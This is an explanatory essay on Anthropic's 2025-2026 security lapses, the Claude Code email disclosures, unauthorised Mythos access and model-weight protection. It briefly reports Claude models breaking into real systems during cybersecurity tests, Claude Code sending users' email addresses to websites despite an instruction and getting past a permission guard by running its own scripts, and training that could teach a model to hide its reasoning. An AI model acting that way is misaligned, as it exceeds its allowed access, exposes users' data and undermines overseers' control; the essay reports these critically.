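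Other AI developers have exposed more sensitive material. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had a database anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. In 2023 Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers, while sharing training data on GitHub, had published a link that gave access to 38 terabytes of internal files, including passwords and employees' private messages. Anthropic says neither of its March leaks exposed customer data.

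So Anthropic's leaks were not unusual in kind, and others have been worse. It is much harder to say whether they were unusually frequent. Nolan's list includes two leaks by Apple in about seven years, whereas Anthropic had three in 13 months, two of Claude Code and one of the file store. On these figures, Anthropic looks considerably more careless, especially since Apple is far larger and has more people who could make such a mistake.

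But the figures do not come from a fair sample. Nolan chose well-known cases to show that other companies make similar mistakes and did not try to count every one. A leak also becomes publicly known only if an outsider notices it and a journalist reports it, and both are more likely for a famous company. Chaofan Shou announced the Claude Code source map within ten hours of its release, while one in an obscure package could stay on npm for years without anyone mentioning it.

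One leak also draws attention to the next. By 31 March reporters had already covered the file store, so they could present the source code leak as Anthropic's second in a week. The source code leak would have been news on its own, but reporters would probably have written less about the company's general competence.

Business choices also affect how many leaks get reported. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which compete with Claude Code, are open source, so their code is already public. If either company shipped a source map of that code by mistake, there would be little to report. The absence of a similar scandal at OpenAI or Google is therefore weak evidence that they package their software carefully.

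A proper comparison would need a full list of accidental exposures at companies of similar size, including those their own staff found, and the number of releases and uploads each company made. No such list is public. However, Apple's two leaks were different mistakes, and none of Nolan's examples is of a company that, like Anthropic, leaked the same product's source code twice in the same way.

### The suspicion of a deliberate leak

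On LessWrong and X, some people wondered whether an insider was responsible, mostly because of the timing. Amodei's memo about the Pentagon had leaked in early March, and the file store and the source code followed within four weeks. The opening post of the LessWrong discussion *The Claude Code Source Leak* described Anthropic as historically "relatively leak-free" until the memo. A reply called the source code leak "suspicious as hell" and added that it happened while Amodei was abroad, making a deal with the Australian government.

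Claude Code had already leaked in February 2025, long before the Pentagon dispute, so the sabotage theory's account of the history is wrong. Amodei's trip isn't evidence of sabotage either, because nobody has explained why a saboteur would need the chief executive to be out of the country.

The timing is more striking, but partly misleading. Journalists reported the two March leaks five days apart, but that is the time between the discovery of one mistake and the making of another. Only the source code leak is known to have begun that week. Nobody has said when the files in the CMS became public, and some may have been open for much longer.

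The methods also make little sense for a deliberate leaker. Somebody who wanted to reveal Mythos could have sent the draft to a reporter, as a recipient of the memo presumably did. Leaving it among thousands of banners and logos and hoping an outsider would query the store would have been very unreliable. An engineer who wanted to release the source code could have copied it and posted it anonymously. Publishing it through Anthropic's own release process would have drawn the company's attention to the few people involved.

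The leaks probably required different access as well. Many employees could have passed on the memo. The CMS was a tool for publishing on the website, and the npm package came from the Claude Code team. One person might have had access to all three, but nothing suggests that anyone did.

Anthropic's response is strong evidence against another possibility, that it leaked the code itself to get attention. The company withdrew the package and, according to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside*, sent a takedown notice so broad that it soon had to retract most of it. A company seeking publicity would have had little reason to antagonize the developers it wanted to impress.

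The package leak is much more likely to have been an accident than deliberate. Cherny, who knew which step had failed, treated it as a fault in the process, and the same mistake had happened before. A participant in the LessWrong discussion also pointed to an open bug in Bun, which did not cause the leak, as a sign of how easily files slip into a release. The package alone cannot prove an accident, because a deliberate omission would leave the same file in the same place, and Anthropic has not published an investigation that would settle the matter.

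### Later incidents

Anthropic has had several later security incidents, but most were unlike the March leaks, in which it published files by mistake. In the incident reported in April, for example, people used the Mythos model without authorisation.

In July 2026, Reddit users showed how to find other people's Claude conversations through Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* puts the number of conversations at 200 or more. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026) adds that some contained cryptocurrency wallet details and access keys for software services.

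These conversations had public links, which Claude creates when a user chooses to share a chat, so they could appear without anyone at Anthropic forgetting a privacy setting. As with the file store, material open to anyone with the address was easier to find than its owners expected. Anthropic also had a warning from a competitor's experience, because shared ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google's results in the summer of 2025.

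The misconfigured test environments that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 are closer to the March leaks, since they also involved a wrong setting that staff did not notice in time. In these cases, however, Anthropic failed to isolate its tests rather than to keep its files confidential.

The incident that most directly affected customers became widely known in November. On 5 November a user complained on Claude Code's GitHub page that the tool had been sending their email address to websites. The user also reported dozens of scam emails a day and blamed the disclosures. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Claude Code : Anthropic reconnaît avoir fait fuiter les adresses e-mail*, notes that nobody has established that the disclosures caused the scam emails.

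The cause was a feature Anthropic had added deliberately. Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team explained that users had complained about Claude inventing names when it credited the author of code, so Anthropic included the user's account email address in the context, the information the model receives with a request. According to *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites* (Cornelißen, 2026), some websites ask automated programs to identify themselves with a contact address. When Claude wrote its own command to fetch a page from such a site, it sometimes put the user's address in the User-Agent header, a line in each web request that normally names the software making it.

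Users found traces of this in their own records. One counted nine requests to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website from three Claude Code subagents, which are helpers the tool starts for parts of a task. Another found 15 disclosures across four projects between August and October. These counts come from individual users, so they do not show how many people were affected.

Unlike the March leaks, this failure came from a design decision rather than a forgotten step. Anthropic did not adequately limit what the model could do with the address. The failure was arguably worse for customers because it exposed their own data, whereas the source code leak mostly harmed Anthropic.

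The email disclosures most resemble the source code leaks in how Anthropic responded to warnings. On 25 April a user reported that Claude Code was adding the account's email address to the context and asked for a way to turn this off. The report was later labelled inactive and closed without a change. More reports followed in June and July. Claessens (2026) also writes, in *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs*, that Anthropic had received warnings for months before it acknowledged the problem.

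Lazzaroni adds that the early reports were about the address being in the context, and not all of them established that Claude had sent it anywhere. The clearest report that it had came on 18 September, when a developer found the address in a request to crates.io, which hosts packages for the programming language Rust. Anthropic had tried to limit the risk since August by including an instruction in the context not to send the address to outside services unless the user asked.

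That instruction did not work reliably, because other things in the model's context, such as a website's request for a contact, can outweigh it. On 2 November Anthropic added a guard that asks for the user's permission before a command sends the address. Hallie acknowledged that the guard missed some cases, such as when Claude writes a script and then runs it. The user who complained on 5 November had seen the problem in a version that already included the guard. Anthropic apologised and said it would remove the address from the context, which was close to what the user in April had wanted.

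In both cases, Anthropic's first remedy did not remove the underlying risk. After February 2025, it removed the exposed code, but its release process could still publish a source map. In August 2026, it told Claude not to disclose the address but kept supplying it to Claude. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they support a more specific criticism than general carelessness: Anthropic had reason to expect both problems and did not reliably guard against them.

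## How much was lost, and what it says about protecting model weights

People who read Anthropic's leaked source code disagreed about how much it was worth. Mowshowitz worried more that a company unable to keep its source code private might also fail to protect its model weights.

### What rivals could learn

Because the Mythos draft leaked, Anthropic lost control over an announcement it made 12 days later. Investors in cybersecurity companies lost more. Mowshowitz writes that the leak cut the value of cybersecurity stocks by $14 billion in an afternoon, and he thought the fall made sense because the draft contained surprising news. But those investors would have learned about the model in April anyway.

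Nolan considered the source code leak potentially more damaging to Anthropic itself, because competitors could study the harness and improve their own products. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, collected what early readers found in the code:

- Claude Code keeps a short index of its notes, loads a note only when it needs it, and can search transcripts of past sessions. A mode called autoDream merges notes and removes duplicates and contradictions.
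- Subagents reuse the processing the model has already done on a conversation, so each one starts with the full context at almost no extra cost.
- Fewer than 20 tools are active by default, out of more than 60.
- Many passages exist only to work around the quirks of particular models.

Such workarounds take a lot of work to develop, because engineers tend to discover a model's quirks when something fails. They are also hard for a rival to reuse, because its models have different quirks.

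The code also revealed Anthropic's plans. According to Axios, it contained dozens of switches for features that looked finished but had not shipped, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle and a way for Claude to review its latest session and apply the lessons later. Axios saw this roadmap as the main new information. But a roadmap loses its value as the company releases the features, and Anthropic had already released one that Axios listed, remote control from a phone.

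Latent Space called the leak embarrassing but "not particularly damaging". It cited the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who found nothing groundbreaking in the code. A developer who posts as Yuchenj_UW expected every AI lab and coding startup to study the code and "close that gap fast". Both could be right, since code with no new ideas can still save a competitor months of trial and error. But the largest rivals had less to gain, because OpenAI and Google already had their own working harnesses.

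Axios correctly predicted that the leak "won't sink Anthropic". The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, which rules out a disaster but not a smaller loss to competitors.

### What attackers could learn

Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, was less worried about direct access to Anthropic's models than about what the code might reveal about its internal systems. He told Nolan that details of internal interfaces and processes could help sophisticated attackers understand how Anthropic deploys its models, and so look for ways around its safeguards.

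LayerX sells security products, as do most of the companies that issued similar warnings. They have relevant expertise, but they also benefit when customers worry. Paz's warning has some basis, because Xie found the addresses of internal databases in the source map. An attacker would still need a way into those databases, and Anthropic said the leak exposed no credentials. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the code to attack Anthropic.

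Readable code also makes it easier to find flaws in Claude Code that would affect its users, though researchers could find flaws without it, as Check Point had in February. Defenders can read the code too, and Mowshowitz welcomed the people who were "suddenly doing deep auditing dives" into it. The clearest harm to outsiders came from malware disguised as copies of the leak, which criminals could spread using only the news of it.

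### Whether the code was already readable

Some people thought Anthropic had lost little because the code had never been much of a secret. In the LessWrong discussion *The Claude Code Source Leak*, one participant had assumed that people were already using Claude Code to decompile itself, or turn its compressed program back into readable code. Axios notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered the tool before the leak, and that Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice.

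Another participant replied that decompiling shows what code does but cannot recover the comments, which explain the programmers' thinking. The leak also let anyone download a readable copy of Claude Code. Before 31 March, a rival had to decide it was worth paying somebody to take the program apart.

The discussion's opening post argued that the weights are the dangerous part of Claude and had not leaked, so the incident was embarrassing and perhaps costly but "not dangerous". This is right about the direct damage. Anthropic lost some commercial secrets, many of which a determined competitor could have worked out, but the leaks did not give anyone a Claude model to run.

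### The inference from source code to weights

Mowshowitz agreed that the leak changed little for users. He saw two dangers in it. One was that people would learn some of Anthropic's "secret sauces by implication". The other was that Anthropic had failed to protect the source code of an important asset, which he called "bad news" for its ability to protect model weights in the future. He gave this argument only a sentence, but it has several steps:

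1. The source code of Claude Code was valuable, and Anthropic wanted to keep it private.
2. Anthropic failed to do so.
3. Protecting source code and protecting weights depend on some of the same things, such as careful staff, enough time for checks, and a habit of repairing known weaknesses.
4. People should therefore be less confident that Anthropic can protect its weights.

Mowshowitz worried that as models become more capable, more skilled thieves will try to steal their weights. He was not suggesting that anyone had already stolen Anthropic's.

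One LessWrong participant disputed the first step, calling Claude Code "mostly a play thing" that Anthropic paid no attention to. That is hard to believe of such a lucrative product, and Anthropic's takedown notices show that it cared about the code. But Anthropic had always given users a compressed version of the program, so it never guarded the code as closely as something that stays on its own servers.

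The third step is harder to assess. The leak is evidence that Anthropic protects its weights badly only if such leaks are more common at companies that do than at companies that protect them well. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would have had a leak like this. Someone who had thought Anthropic equally likely to be in either group should then raise the chance that it protects its weights badly from 50% to 60%. If the two rates were the same, that estimate should stay at 50%.

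The accidents at Apple and Google suggest that the two rates are close. But Anthropic had leaked Claude Code's source before, which makes the evidence stronger, because fewer careful companies would repeat such a mistake after a warning.

Mowshowitz also had reason to consider indirect evidence because he regards version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a "trust me" document, under which the company does whatever it feels is responsible. When a policy commits a company to fewer specific measures, outsiders have to rely more on general signs of competence.

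Mowshowitz returned to the subject in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that if AI safety mainly requires good intentions and operational excellence, Anthropic has "some non-excellent operations to fix" but could probably manage it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argued that Amodei has to believe excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risks of AI acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks the problem is harder than that. Operational lapses are more awkward for Amodei's position than for Mowshowitz's, because Amodei's case for building advanced AI depends on doing it carefully.

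### What Anthropic has committed to

One could reply to Mowshowitz that Anthropic protects its weights with different and much stricter controls. Under the ASL-3 standard, for example, employees need a second person's approval to access them. But in an earlier version of its scaling policy, Anthropic said it would judge the standard by whether a model was "highly protected" against theft of its weights by non-state attackers, which excluded a hostile government's intelligence service.

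RAND, an American research organisation, published a more detailed scale in 2024. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers an organisation could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who work alone or in small groups and take whatever opportunities they find.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations.
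- Level 5: most operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

ASL-3's target is closest to level 3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most AI labs at level 2 or 3 and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a copy of Anthropic's announcement of that policy, cites RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies.

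Version 3 also changed what Anthropic promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company acting alone could fall behind less careful rivals. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

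Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's recommendation for the industry specifies RAND's level 4 and covers insiders, including the chief executive. He thought Anthropic should try very hard to meet at least the standard it wants everyone to meet, but doubted that the policy would make it do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has separate sections for the industry recommendations and the company's own roadmap.

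The argument about rivals is somewhat persuasive when applied to security. If several companies have similar models, a thief can target whichever company guards its weights least, so one company's extra spending on security achieves little. The argument is weaker when one model is well ahead of the others, as Anthropic believed Mythos was at hacking, because a thief can't steal a comparable model from another company.

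In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it expects its current measures to keep protecting its model weights against most attackers, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future ones.

### Whether the leaks tested these controls

Neither leak tested the controls on model weights, because nobody asked for access to weights or tried to copy them. The engineer who packaged Claude Code could not have published a model by the same mistake, since a large model's weights are far too big for an npm package and there is no reason to keep them in the project's folder. The CMS held images, documents and web pages.

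RAND's scale ranks organisations by the attackers they can stop, and there was no attacker in March. A company at level 4 could still forget to exclude a source map, so that mistake doesn't show what level a company has reached.

The leaks are therefore only indirect evidence about the weights, and they mostly suggest a weakness in configuration. If Anthropic protected its weights with a single step, as it did its drafts and source code, one error could give a thief access.

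Later disclosures show that this weakness extended beyond the blog and the npm package. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, discusses cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The company said it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. It attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security", the same charge critics had made in March.

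Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning in a fraction of training runs. The company tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in its training systems. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them.

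These episodes support the third step of Mowshowitz's argument better than the March leaks do, because they show similar errors in systems that Anthropic had strong safety reasons to get right. But they do not show that anyone could have taken the weights. Anthropic said its internal security did not contribute to the break-ins it reported in July, which happened in an outside company's test environment.

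### The security drive that began in April

The same August post describes a company-wide effort to strengthen security that began in early April 2026 and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

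Two of the changes directly help protect the weights. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which makes it harder for an intruder to send stolen weights out.

These improvements also show that Anthropic had not fully followed its own 2023 recommendation that nobody have standing access to critical systems, because in April 2026 it still had accounts with such access to remove. That does not mean it had ignored its rule about a second person's approval, since an account can reach a system without being able to open the weights stored there. Blocking traffic by default applies a principle that the CMS lacked, which is to deny access unless someone grants it.

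The effort started within days of the source code leak, but Anthropic does not mention the leaks. It calls the decision proactive and says that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, that Anthropic's own use of AI agents had outgrown its older methods of control, and that the company was adding new infrastructure quickly. These are good reasons, and planning on this scale may well have begun before 31 March. Mowshowitz had hoped that the leak would be "a wakeup call", but there is no evidence that it was.

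In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027 to protect its weights and training from attack. It is also testing isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world and are among the strongest defences against theft. In May it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had not put comparable effort into physical security.

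### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

A more serious failure than either leak came to light in April. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relates Bloomberg's account that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared.

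Anthropic confirmed much less. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through an outside supplier's environment.

John Gruber wrote about the report on 23 April in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). He argued that if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, the unauthorized access was "a colossal screw up", and people should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had access too. If the access did not matter, he argued, Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. He also noted that the incident came just weeks after the source code leak.

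David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the model had "already been breached by China". Lindner inferred this from the forum group's success and offered no separate evidence. Lindner had better grounds for saying that someone was likely to let in an outsider, because Anthropic had given access to about 40 companies, where thousands of people could probably use the model.

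Gruber's dilemma is fair when applied to use of the model. If hobbyists could get in, a skilled intelligence service might have done so too. But using a model is very different from having its weights. A user sends requests to a model on someone else's computers, and the operator can record or refuse those requests and close the account. None of these controls works against someone who has stolen the weights, and Anthropic could not get them back. Nothing in Bloomberg's account, as Gruber and Quiroz-Gutierrez relate it, suggests that the group obtained the weights.

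Unauthorised use can still do harm. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos because of what people might do with it, and someone with weeks of access could look for software flaws or collect answers to train another model. The incident is also more relevant to protecting weights than the March leaks were, because people got past a restriction that Anthropic had set deliberately. At most, it shows that suppliers can be a weak point in the weights' security, which matters for anything Anthropic entrusts to them.

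The episode also lends some support to Paz's warning about internal details. According to Bloomberg, the group used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, the training-data startup breached in March. The information did not come from Anthropic's own leaks, but its use shows that outsiders can later benefit from knowing how a company works.

### The delay in November

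On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and Amodei named the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment as the two things to improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws he wanted. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about the delay in full.

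He did not say in that passage which security controls fell short, but he did say that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

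Some reports conflated this delay with a separate decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week pause in the release of a model. But it quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Those classifiers stop people from misusing a model through Anthropic's products, but they don't stop a thief from copying it.

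Amodei knows how Anthropic protects its model weights, so his statement is better evidence about their security than anything that leaked in March. It meant that the protection was not yet good enough for the next model, even after the spring's work. This partly supports Mowshowitz's worry about the future. But the standard Amodei described rises as models become more powerful, and falling short of it does not mean that the existing protections had failed. Accepting a costly delay to improve security also suggests that Anthropic takes the problem seriously.

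A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was presenting a natural gap as a sacrifice. Outsiders can't easily check, because they don't know the company's training schedule. Another commenter supported the delay but thought stronger protection for the weights had been "needed for a long time".

### Outside checks

Anthropic's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications involve outside audits of its general information security, but neither tests whether a state-backed attacker could steal model weights. In August, Anthropic also said it planned to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems.

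By November Anthropic had gone further and given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Johnson calls "employee-like access" to its models. They can examine a model's capabilities and behaviour, but that is not an audit of the defences around its weights.

Some secrecy about those defences is reasonable. Anthropic omits details from its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. An outside auditor could examine the controls and publish a judgement without revealing how they work. That would give the public much better evidence of how well the weights are protected than a misplaced source map does.
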